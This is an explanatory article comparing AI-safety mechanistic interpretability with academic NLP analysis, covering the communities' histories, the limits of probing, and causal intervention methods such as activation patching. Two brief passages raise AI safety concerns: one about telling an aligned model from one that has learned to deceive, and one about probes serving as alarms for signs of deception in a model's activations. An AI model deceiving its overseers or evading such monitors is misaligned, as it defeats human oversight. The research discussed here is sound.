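# Safety researchers' criticisms of academic NLP analysis and conference review norms

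## The two research communities and the three complaints

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have studied language models in this way since about 2016. They publish mainly at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). A second group began studying language models in 2021 and called its work mechanistic interpretability. Many of its members came from AI safety, a field that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Safety researchers make three complaints about the academic work and its institutions: probing, a standard NLP technique, shows correlation but not causation; peer reviewers reward novelty and benchmark gains over understanding; and review cycles and page limits are poorly suited to exploratory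 work.

### Activations, probes, circuits and peer review

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers and computes new ones, called activations. Activations change with every input, unlike the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what each layer does. If a model represents "run" as a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, the difference lies somewhere among hundreds or thousands of unlabeled activations.

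A probe is one way to look for part-of-speech information in a model. The researcher runs many sentences through the model, saves the activation at each word, and trains a small classifier to predict the word's part of speech from that activation alone. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the activations carry information about part of speech. This result doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

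A circuit is a set of model components and connections that, on some researcher's account, carries out a particular behaviour. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (December 2022), Neel Nanda defined it as the part of a network that computes later features from earlier ones. Features are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is Python code". Nanda admitted that the term "circuit" is fuzzy. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. It needs two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Given "ABABA", the heads together find an earlier "A" and the "B" that followed it, then make the model more likely to predict "B" next. To check such an explanation, researchers often stop the network partway, overwrite an activation, let the run continue and see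 whether the output changes as predicted.

Most of this work reaches other academics through conferences, which all review papers in much the same way. Authors submit a paper by a deadline, within a page limit and usually without their names on it. A few reviewers, mostly authors in the same field, score the paper and write comments, and the authors may reply. An area chair, a more senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, reads the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. The programme chairs then make the decision. If the paper is rejected, its authors can revise it and submit it to another conference.

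The reviewers are volunteers. In *Throwback Thursday*, a post about how much weight researchers put on acceptance, Colin Raffel describes reviewers as having far more papers than they have time to consider properly. He partly blames authors, who have good reason to write many middling papers and resubmit each one until it is accepted by chance.

### Two histories

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the fullest account of how the two groups formed. Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the NLP side and published the paper at an NLP workshop, so their history is not neutral, though they discussed it with leading figures from the other group before publishing it.

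They date the first focused NLP analyses to 2016, when researchers were asking what recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, had learned about grammar. Interest grew after 2017 with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because transformers quickly led on standard NLP tasks and nobody could say how they did it. Many people doing this work still had trouble finding an audience until November 2018, when the first BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural language models, was held. It immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. In July 2020 the main ACL conference gave the subject its own track, "Interpretability and Analysis". By then NLP researchers had used probes, attention maps and studies of single neurons, and had checked some of their findings with causal interventions.

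The safety community's work began with image classifiers. In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, the first article in a series on the website Distill called the Circuits thread. They wanted to explain a classifier's neurons by reading its weights, for example by showing how a family of neurons detects curves at different angles. The series ran until April 2021. Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, an AI company, and in December 2021 they began a second series, the Transformer Circuits thread, about language models. Its first report compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The report on induction heads followed in March 2022.

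By Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, these researchers' methods for studying language models continued existing work in NLP, but their culture was new. Many recruits came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Often they came because of the argument that language models could become an existential risk and that understanding them might reduce it. Nanda, for example, had worked with Olah at Anthropic and was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team when he spoke to Filan (2023), who hosts a podcast on AI risk, early that year. He expected systems at or beyond human level, and thought it might be hard to tell an aligned one from one that had learned to deceive. He wanted to know what algorithms such a system was running, which he called an extremely high standard.

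Until mid-2023, people in this community shared most of their findings on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Few appeared in academic venues or even as preprints, so many NLP researchers did not know that the community existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe suspect that safety researchers, in turn, mistook the NLP researchers' absence from the forums for lack of interest.

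Papers under the new label reached ICLR, a general machine-learning conference, in 2023. But in slides from November 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe still describe the newcomers as rarely attending NLP venues such as ACL conferences and BlackboxNLP, despite invitations.

Histories written from inside the safety community tend to start later. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, centres his on Olah, whom he describes as one of the first to attempt a systematic programme for understanding the inner workings of neural networks. He concedes that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influences his view. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular guides to the field often begin their reading on language models in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who relied on them would miss the first five years of NLP work.

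### What "mechanistic" was set against

Olah coined the word "mechanistic" to separate his work on circuits from other interpretability work of about 2018, notably saliency maps, as he explained in 2024 posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote. This origin does not support reading the word as a rebuke to NLP researchers for finding only correlations through probing. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affected an image classifier's decision. Saliency maps were the dominant interpretability method in computer vision, but several research groups had already shown that they could mislead. Shortly before Olah left Google Brain, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such sceptics to take a second look.

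Olah was recalling this some years later, but it is consistent with what the field was like then. Machine learning research was still mostly about vision. Saphra had counted the references in papers from ICML 2020, another general machine-learning conference, and found that over three times as many papers cited the leading vision conference as cited any ACL conference. NLP researchers borrowed saliency methods only occasionally. So when Olah's group moved to language models and kept the name, the name no longer distinguished the group much from the researchers already working on them.

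The meaning of "mechanistic" then loosened, and Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current uses. In the strictest, mechanistic work must identify causal mechanisms inside the model. In a looser technical use, any study of a model's internals qualifies. The other two uses are social. The word can mean whatever the safety-rooted community produces, or all interpretability research. Some NLP work meets the strictest test and still does not get the label, which suggests that the social uses often determine which work does.

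### Who counts as a safety researcher

A safety researcher here is someone who came to the study of model internals through the AI safety or alignment community. Saphra and Wiegreffe similarly assign a paper to a community by its lead authors' background and networks, regardless of the method it uses.

Researchers get harder to sort into the two communities every year. Nanda himself published at BlackboxNLP in 2023, with Lee and Wattenberg. Their paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied a network trained on the board game Othello. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, has written papers about circuits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists Nanda and staff of the safety organisation Apollo Research as co-authors with academics such as David Bau and Martin Wattenberg. Potts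 wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) for a joint meeting of academic and industry researchers that Anthropic had helped to organise. Most of the complaints date from an earlier, more divided time or look back on it.

### The complaints in their makers' words

Nanda's 2022 glossary contains the mildest statement of the difference. Under the heading "The Broader Interpretability Field", he tried to say what set mechanistic interpretability apart but did not define it. He wrote that the field "mostly feels distinct to me" in its culture, its research taste, the results that excite people and the kinds of evidence they care about. He described these as vibes, warned that he was biased, and allowed that his field was arguably a sub-field of the wider effort to look inside models. The distinction was hard to maintain even within the glossary. Saphra and Wiegreffe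 point out that he counted activation patching (swapping an activation from one input into the model's run on another) as mechanistic, but not the 2022 paper he credited with the technique.

Nanda had been blunter that autumn in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, where he called himself "pretty meh about the majority of the academic field of interpretability" because he rarely found its insights useful in his own work. He felt the same about the literature on BERT, the language model that NLP researchers had studied most closely, though he admitted that he did not know that literature well. He also told readers to skim a survey of the academic field, partly to check whether he was being arrogant. He dismissed most of the field but raised the three complaints about probing or review norms at most in passing.

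Nanda made the complaint about probes explicitly in a March 2023 post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. He wrote that probes on their own can mislead and "don't necessarily tell us that the model uses ...". The probe might be picking up a leftover, or a side effect of some more useful computation. However, he was discussing a paper by Kenneth Li and colleagues about the Othello network, not NLP research, and he thought their causal interventions had largely answered the worry. By the end of the post, after his own experiments, he was calling probing "surprisingly legit".

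The clearest statement of the novelty complaint came much later, in Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (May 2025). He argued that reviewers overvalue novelty and so push authors towards ambitious, shaky claims and away from simple, rigorous ones. In his view, careful replications and negative results add to knowledge, but many reviewers do not treat them as new. He immediately qualified this by saying that he is also bored by papers that apply a method in a standard setting where he already expects it to work. He made a narrower version of the complaint in the 2022 reading list, where he wished for more papers on how to visualise weights without misleading the reader and said that researchers rarely have an incentive to publish on such questions.

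The part of the complaint about benchmarks goes back further, to *Zoom In*. Olah and his co-authors noted that some researchers wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods, and they proposed the standards of natural science as another option. They presented this as a choice open to a young field and did not accuse reviewers of anything. Nanda advises beginners to pick projects with an obvious story and gives the example of a method that beats the state of the art on some metric.

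In the same 2025 post, he also objected to page limits. He wrote that his paper on grokking, the sudden improvement that some networks show long after they have memorised their training data, was really two papers, which fortunately shared a theme, and that he and his co-authors had to compress both into the space for one. He mentioned other reasonable objections to the paper format but did not discuss them. In a 2023 post that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, he had described adapting this research for academic readers as "a bunch of effort", worth making in the hope of more academic interest. Forum commenters objected to slow review, arguing that a blog post could reach as many machine-learning researchers as a paper in a fraction of the time.

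Nearly all the explicit statements are Nanda's. He has written some of the field's most widely used guides, so his opinions spread, but they are one researcher's opinions, and he hedged most of them. He aimed the remark about probes at a technique and the remarks about novelty and page limits at machine-learning papers in general, and he didn't single out the ACL in any of them. Advice from 2025 is also weak evidence of why people stayed on forums in 2021.

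*Mechanistic?* lists the ACL's former preprint policy among the reasons safety researchers were discouraged from submitting. A 2025 survey, *Unboxing the Black Box*, describes a clash in which "MI proponents" defended their detailed, mechanistic explanations as a source of deeper insight, and it attributes this view to the group as a whole. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) contrast the field with older interpretability work that relied mostly on inputs and outputs or on attribution methods such as saliency. This contrast is close to Olah's original one, and it poorly describes the NLP researchers who had been studying internal activations since 2016.

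Some safety researchers also had a reason to avoid publication that was separate from their criticisms of academia. In April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, whether findings about model internals might speed up AI capabilities more than they helped safety. They concluded that the answer depended on the work. Two months earlier, Nanda had told Filan that speeding up capabilities was his best guess at how his own research could do harm.

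## What a probe measures, and what it cannot show

The complaint about probing is the easiest of the three to check, because anyone can write down the procedure and repeat it. Whether the complaint is justified depends on what a researcher concludes from the result.

### From activations to an accuracy figure

To train a part-of-speech probe for English, researchers often use the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-tagged text with 45 tags and about 40,000 training sentences. They run the sentences through the model and pair each word's activations in a chosen layer, a vector of numbers *h*, with that word's tag *y*.

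The simplest kind of probe is linear: it gives each tag a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h* plus a constant, and converts the scores into probabilities. Write *q*(*y* | *h*) for the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the average penalty over the *N* training words as small as possible:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 q(y_i \mid h_i)$$

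The probe's training loss is close to zero when it confidently predicts the right tag, one bit when it gives the right tag a probability of one half, and large when it confidently predicts a wrong tag. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences and report the share of words it tags correctly. If they repeat this for every layer, they learn roughly which layers the tags are easiest to read from.

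A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. In the critical survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical score of 87.8 is high or low. Researchers usually answer by training the same probe on something simpler for comparison, such as word vectors that ignore context or the activations of a network with random weights.

Accuracy also puts a rough lower bound on the information that *h* carries about *y*. Information here means a reduction in uncertainty, counted in bits:

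$$I(y;h) = H(y) - H(y \mid h)$$

*H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activations, and *H*(*y* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. No probe can predict better than *h* allows, so good predictions on new sentences are evidence that the information is there. A property with two equally common values has one bit of uncertainty. If a probe predicts it correctly 90% of the time, a standard result called Fano's inequality guarantees that the activations carry at least 0.53 bits of information about it. At 100% accuracy the bound is the full bit, and at 50%, the rate of blind guessing, it is zero.

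The bound is rough because researchers estimate the accuracy from a limited sample. Low accuracy also does not show that the information is absent from the activations, since a probe can fail because it is too simple or had too few examples. Belinkov quotes several early studies that took low accuracy as a sign that the model did not represent the property.

### Decodable but unused

A hypothetical network that judges film reviews has two hidden units. The first, *h*₁, is +1 if the review is favourable and −1 if it is unfavourable. The second, *h*₂, is +1 if the verb is in the past tense and −1 if it is in the present. The network outputs the score 2*h*₁ + 0*h*₂, and a score above zero means a positive verdict. Deleting a unit means setting it to zero during a run, which Nanda calls pruning in his glossary.

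| Review | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Score | Score without *h*₂ | Score without *h*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was great" | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| "It is great" | +1 | −1 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| "It was dull" | −1 | +1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| "It is dull" | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

A probe for tense can reach 100% accuracy by answering "past" whenever *h*₂ is above zero. A probe for sentiment can also reach 100%, by reading *h*₁. The two probes are equally accurate, but the network uses only sentiment: deleting *h*₂ changes none of its scores, while deleting *h*₁ leaves it unable to classify any input.

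A better probe would not help, because whether a network uses a property depends on what happens after *h*, which the probing study doesn't measure. If the output were changed to 2*h*₁ + 5*h*₂, tense would decide every verdict, but the activations would stay the same, and so would the probe's training data, weights and accuracy. In a network this small, the zero in the original formula is easy to see. In a large model, thousands of later components might read a given activation, and the practical way to find out whether the model uses the property is to change the activation and measure the output.

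The example is contrived, but trained networks also hold information that their task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 pairs for training. Since tense never varied, it could not help a network choose the right answer. They trained some sentence encoders on these pairs and others on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets for tense.

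The probes did about equally well on both. For one encoder, accuracy was 82.8% after training on the past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on the ordinary ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The test verbs had not appeared in the probe's training data, so the probe could not have memorised their tenses.

Much of the information came from the encoders' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the two figures for the same type of encoder fell to about 63% and 64%, still above chance and nearly equal.

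A second experiment used no natural language. A network had to judge whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter, and the experimenters inserted a *c* at a random place in a random half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it far more often than chance. With smaller networks, the probe did worse while task performance held steady, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep information that the task doesn't require.

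The encoders were small and of types that predate the transformer, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's models. The experiments show that probe accuracy would have been about the same whether or not tense mattered to the task, but they don't show that the ordinary encoders ignored tense. One clear case like this is enough to show that a probe can find a property in a model without the model relying on it.

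The philosophers Millière and Buckner make the same point in terms of representation in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. They imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. An observer with good enough instruments might work out the word they spell from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. They adopt the philosopher Harding's three conditions for representation: the activation carries information about the feature, it influences behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and the model can get the feature wrong. Ordinary probing tests only the first condition. The tense unit in the toy network meets it but fails the second.

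### When the probe learns the task itself

The probe in the toy network only had to read off one number. Researchers often use stronger probes, small neural networks with one or two hidden layers, and these raise a separate doubt. A strong probe might identify the word "walk" from the activation and learn that "walk" is usually a verb. It would then score well even if the model had computed nothing about the word's role in the sentence.

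In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can memorize arbitrary tags. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag the same wherever the word appeared. For example, "walk" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence, and "the" as a plural noun. The tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can only learn them by memorizing each word's tag. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

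They tried it on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using part of speech and a second task in which the probe must find the word that each word depends on grammatically. For the second control task they gave each word one of three random rules: attach to yourself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. These are their results for ELMo's first layer after the word vectors:

| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
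|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependency, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On part of speech, the stronger probe gained a tenth of a point in accuracy but lost more than 21 points of selectivity. On dependencies, it learned the random rules slightly better than the real grammar. Dropout, the method researchers most often used to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units improved it with almost no loss of accuracy.

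Selectivity can also change the conclusion drawn from a study. With the stronger probe, selectivity was 8.8 on ELMo's second layer and only 1.6 on an untrained network, where the probe could rely more on recognising words. Part-of-speech accuracy was 97.0% on ELMo and 97.1% on the untrained network, so a reader who saw only the accuracies might conclude that ELMo's training had added nothing.

Within a year other NLP researchers had attacked the idea at its root. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the whole worry about strong probes rests on a confusion. If the purpose of probing is to estimate how much information *h* carries about *y*, then the average penalty *L*, measured on new data, gives a bound:

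$$I(y;h) \ge H(y) - L$$

A more accurate probe makes *L* smaller and brings the bound closer to the true value. Researchers should therefore use the best probe they can build, however complicated. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it.

Their next, more damaging argument uses the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, which states that no computation on a signal can add information about its source. A model computes its activations from the sentence, so the activations cannot hold more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. They also cannot hold less if different sentences always produce different activations, because the sentence could then in principle be recovered from them. Activations are long lists of real numbers, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to produce exactly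 the same ones. The sentence and its activations must therefore hold the same amount of information about parts of speech, and a perfect probe would measure only how well English sentences determine parts of speech, which reveals nothing about the model.

Pimentel and colleagues then measured how much a multilingual version of BERT added to fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part-of-speech tag was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits and the best probe on fastText left 0.39, a gain of 0.16 bits for BERT. The estimated gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages they tested and negative in the other six. Their own theory rules out a negative gain, and they attributed the result to imperfect probes and limited training data. On the harder task of labelling grammatical relations, BERT did better in all eleven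 languages, by 12% at most.

Those impossible results show where the argument stops applying. Under this argument, information counts as present however hard it is to extract. A compressed file contains the same information as the original text, but a reader has to decompress it first, and a neural network layer can do only a limited amount of computation on its input. Pimentel and colleagues accept this. They suggest that researchers who prefer simple probes have really been interested in how easily a later component could extract the information, and they ask for a rigorous way to measure that.

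They also objected to control tasks. The ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. But knowing a language involves a lot of memorising, and they saw no reason to penalise it. They proposed another baseline, which compares the activations with a version stripped of context. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) compared the two criteria in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* and, in Belinkov's summary, found them almost equivalent in theory and in experiments.

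A measure of ease came from Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They recast probing as a problem of sending messages. Alice has the activations and the tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. In one version of the scheme she sends the first 0.1% of the tags without any compression. Both of them train the same probe on that portion, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on until Bob has all the tags. With *K* possible tags and *t*₁ words in the first portion, the total length is

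$$t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{j} \log_2 q_j(\text{portion } j+1)$$

where *q*ⱼ is the probe trained on the first *j* portions. If the tags follow a simple pattern in the activations, the early probes already predict well and the message is short. If a probe succeeds only after memorising thousands of separate words, Alice pays for all the words it had not yet memorised.

The difference was clearest at ELMo's input layer, which holds word vectors without context. A strong probe reached 96.3% accuracy on the random tags and only 93.7% on the real ones, so accuracy was misleading. The message took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten different probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the message was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

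In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argued that probing studies should show the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity across a range of probes, because a researcher who reports only one of the two can easily game the result. Naomi Saphra, the second author, later wrote the history of the two communities.

The corrected measures do not always agree. For part of speech, ELMo's second layer scores higher than its first on selectivity, by 31.4 to 26.0 with a linear probe. The first layer does better on message length, at 96 kilobits against 115. Both studies used the same model and the same treebank. The second layer scores higher on selectivity because word identity is harder to recover there, whereas message length measures the total effort of recovering the tags. Which layer represents part of speech best therefore depends on whether "best" refers to selectivity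 or message length.

Later work has continued to use control tasks and find limits to them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, which made it the least selective in the comparison, although the study's other tests had ranked it as the most selective. The study traced this contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that success on random tags comes entirely from the probe, not the representation.

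*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, also teaches selectivity as a standard check. It describes the control task loosely, as giving random labels to inputs, and leaves out that each word keeps its label. This detail matters because if every occurrence of a word got a new random label, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, and every successful probe would look selective.

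*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea more carefully. Its probes predict whether patching a particular hidden state into another run will succeed. Patching succeeds more often from early positions in a chain of reasoning than from late ones, so a probe might learn only to recognise the position. One control therefore gives each position a fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for each word. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control.

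All these corrections strengthen the evidence that information is present or easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. In the two-unit network, a linear probe can recover tense perfectly from a single number, and Alice could send the tense labels in very few bits, even though the network's output does not depend on tense.

### Who made the point first

Belinkov describes the gap between probe and model as a main limitation of the method, under the heading "Correlation vs. causation". Researchers use the trained model only to produce activations. They train the probe separately and measure its accuracy without reference to the model's original task. The result can show that the activations correlate with a property, but not that the property affects the model's predictions.

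He credits this point to a survey he published with James Glass in 2019 and to a 2017 study of machine translation by Vanmassenhove, Du and Way. Vanmassenhove and her colleagues could extract tense information from inside a translation system, but found that some of it might be lost by the time the system produced its output. Hupkes and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a complicated probe might pick up features the network did not use, though they trusted linear probes more than the later evidence justifies.

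NLP researchers were warning that a probe need not reveal what a model uses before Olah and his colleagues published *Zoom In* in March 2020. A journal accepted Belinkov's survey in September 2021, three months before Anthropic's first report on language models, and printed it in 2022. Nanda gave the same warning in March 2023.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a joint statement of the safety community's open problems, appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in September 2025. Sharkey and colleagues write there that probes detect "correlations, rather than causal variables", and do not claim to be the first to say so. They cite Ravichander and colleagues, Belinkov's survey, and the work of Elazar and colleagues on removing a property from a model's activations to see what changes. Belinkov also co-wrote one of the other two papers. The criticism therefore rests on the same academic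 literature it is supposed to be aimed at.

The complaint did apply to some published work. Belinkov writes that early work largely assumed that models use what probes find, and Ravichander and colleagues observed in 2020 that a growing number of papers used probes to identify the information a model relies on. Belinkov quotes examples of this overreach but does not measure how common it was, so the share of the probing literature that deserves the criticism is unknown. Looking back, Saphra and Wiegreffe stress how quickly the scrutiny came.

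Belinkov suggests measuring a probe's complexity if the question is how easily someone can extract a property, and intervening on the activations if the question is whether the model uses it. The safety version of the criticism sets a stricter default. Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to generate hypotheses, which other methods then have to test. This rule suits safety researchers, who nearly always want to know how a model produces its behaviour, but it would be an odd rule for a linguist who wants to know what a network can learn about grammar from raw text.

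The two groups were also looking for different things. An NLP researcher usually began with a property from linguistics and asked whether the activations encoded it. In his glossary, Nanda normally reserves the word "feature" for a property that the model does represent, not one it could represent in theory, and he expects features to be useful for computing the output. By that definition, tense in the two-unit network hardly counts as a finding.

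But the glossary then explains "useful" as sharing information with the correct output, which is again a correlation. Suppose most of the unfavourable reviews were in the past tense. The tense unit would then share information with the correct verdict and pass Nanda's test, even though no other part of the model uses it. Nanda was writing informal notes and called the concept fuzzy himself, but the slip shows how easily even people who have made a point of avoiding this mistake can repeat it.

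### What probing can answer

Probing remains a sound way to test whether a model contains a piece of information, and where, which is enough for some purposes. Engineers often feed one model's activations into another system, and Ravichander and colleagues point out that what matters then is what the activations contain, regardless of why. Someone building a tense detector on top of the two-unit network would benefit from the second unit. Similarly, a safety team that wants a probe to raise an alarm when a model's activations show signs of deception needs the alarm to be reliable, whether or not the model itself uses the signal.

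Some results have also been useful in engineering. Probes and other methods had suggested that the lower layers of language models deal mostly with local patterns and the higher layers with relationships across a whole text. In 2020 Cao and colleagues used this to redesign a question-answering model so that its lower layers process the question and the passage separately. Belinkov cites the case but admits that there were few others like it.

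A failed probe can also help researchers rule out hypotheses before they start more laborious experiments. If a layer carries no information about a property, later components that depend only on that layer cannot use it, though the presence of information does not prove that they do. Before ruling out a hypothesis, researchers have to make sure that the probe was strong enough, had enough data, and was applied in the right place, since a transformer may store information about one word at the position of another.

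Conclusions from probes therefore need careful wording. The evidence supports the claim that a linear probe recovers part of speech from ELMo's first layer with 97.2% accuracy and a selectivity of 26. ELMo may also use this part-of-speech information to predict the next word, but testing that requires changing the activations and checking whether the predictions change.

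## Causal experiments in NLP before and alongside mechanistic interpretability

The complaint that NLP researchers found only correlations applies to probing but not to their whole field, because some of them also ran causal interventions, in which they changed a model's activations to see what happened to its output. In 2016, Jiwei Li, Will Monroe and Dan Jurafsky published a paper on understanding networks by erasing parts of their representations. More elaborate experiments followed from 2018.

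### Steering a model through its activations

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) studied how a language model tracks whether a subject is singular or plural. The model was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Language models often choose the wrong verb form when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "the key to the cabinets is". The researchers trained probes to read the subject's number from the model's internal state after each word. In sentences where the model later chose the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any distracting noun had appeared.

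They then used the probes to correct the model. Just after the subject, they paused the model and shifted its activations slightly in the direction that would move the probe's prediction towards the right answer, then let it process the rest of the sentence as usual. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the original model scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests" (−5.70 against −5.75). After the correction, the score for "suggest" fell to −6.44, well below the score for "suggests".

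The share of correct verbs rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The samples were small, so these gains amount to about three of the 41 ordinary sentences and about 18 of the 369 nonsense ones. The researchers also had to supply the right answer, so the method could not repair a model in practice. It did show that the probes had detected information the model used, because changing unused information would not have affected the verbs. The paper appeared at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, 16 months before *Zoom In*.

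In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) intervened on single neurons. They trained 18 translation systems and ranked each neuron by how closely it correlated with neurons in the other systems, on the theory that separately trained networks would learn the same important things. They then tested the ranking by setting neurons to zero. In an English–Spanish system, zeroing the top 50 of 500 neurons lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3.

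They also overwrote the neuron that best predicted tense with a value based on its average activations for past and present verbs. This changed the English–Spanish system's translation from past to present in 67% of 1,225 cases, and from present to past in 49% of a larger set. In the English–French system, it changed the verb in the translation of "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" from "a appuyé" (supported) to "appuie" (supports). Other properties were harder to control. Even with five neurons, the best success rate was 37% for number (singular or plural) and 21% for grammatical gender, perhaps because the systems spread these properties over more neurons.

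### Activation patching step by step

In these experiments, the researchers chose the new activation values themselves. A model might never produce such values on its own, so a change in the output could be caused by the values being unusual. Activation patching reduces this problem by taking the new value from the model's run on a second input.

Suppose a model has to complete sentence A, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right word is "Mary". Sentence B changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right word. For each run, the researcher records a score *s*, the model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". A logit is the raw number a model gives each possible next word before converting these numbers into probabilities.

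1. Run the model on A and record *s*.
2. Run the model on B, record *s* and save the activations.
3. Run the model on A again. When the computation reaches the component under test, overwrite its activation with the one saved from B. Let the run finish and record *s*.

The effect of a component *z* is the change in the score:

$$\text{effect}(z) = s(A \text{ with } z \text{ from } B) - s(A)$$

The numbers below are invented, for a model with three attention heads of interest:

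| Run | Score *s* | Change from A |
|---|---|---|
| A, unchanged | 3.0 | |
| B, unchanged | −3.0 | −6.0 |
| A with head 1 from B | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| A with head 2 from B | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| A with head 3 from B | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| A with heads 1 and 3 from B | −1.0 | −4.0 |

Changing the whole sentence moves the score by −6, and patching head 1 alone produces a third of that change. A probe might well read the names from head 2, but patching that head doesn't change the answer. Patching head 3 alone has almost no effect, but patching it together with head 1 has nearly twice the effect of their separate patches added together. This suggests that head 3 partly compensates when head 1 fails, which a researcher who patches one component at a time would miss.

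The result also depends on the second sentence. A and B have the same grammar, so a head that deals only with grammar will show no effect, even if the model depends on it. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, that the choice of replacement value strongly affects which components appear to matter.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

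In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Causal mediation analysis, a name they borrowed from statistics, separates the routes by which a cause has its effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also give patients headaches for which they take aspirin, which then affects the disease too. The aspirin is a mediator. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators because the input changes them and they change the output.

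They wanted to know which parts of GPT-2 carry gender stereotypes. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" was 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They defined the total effect of changing the word as the proportional change in the ratio:

$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

To measure the indirect effect, which runs through a single neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

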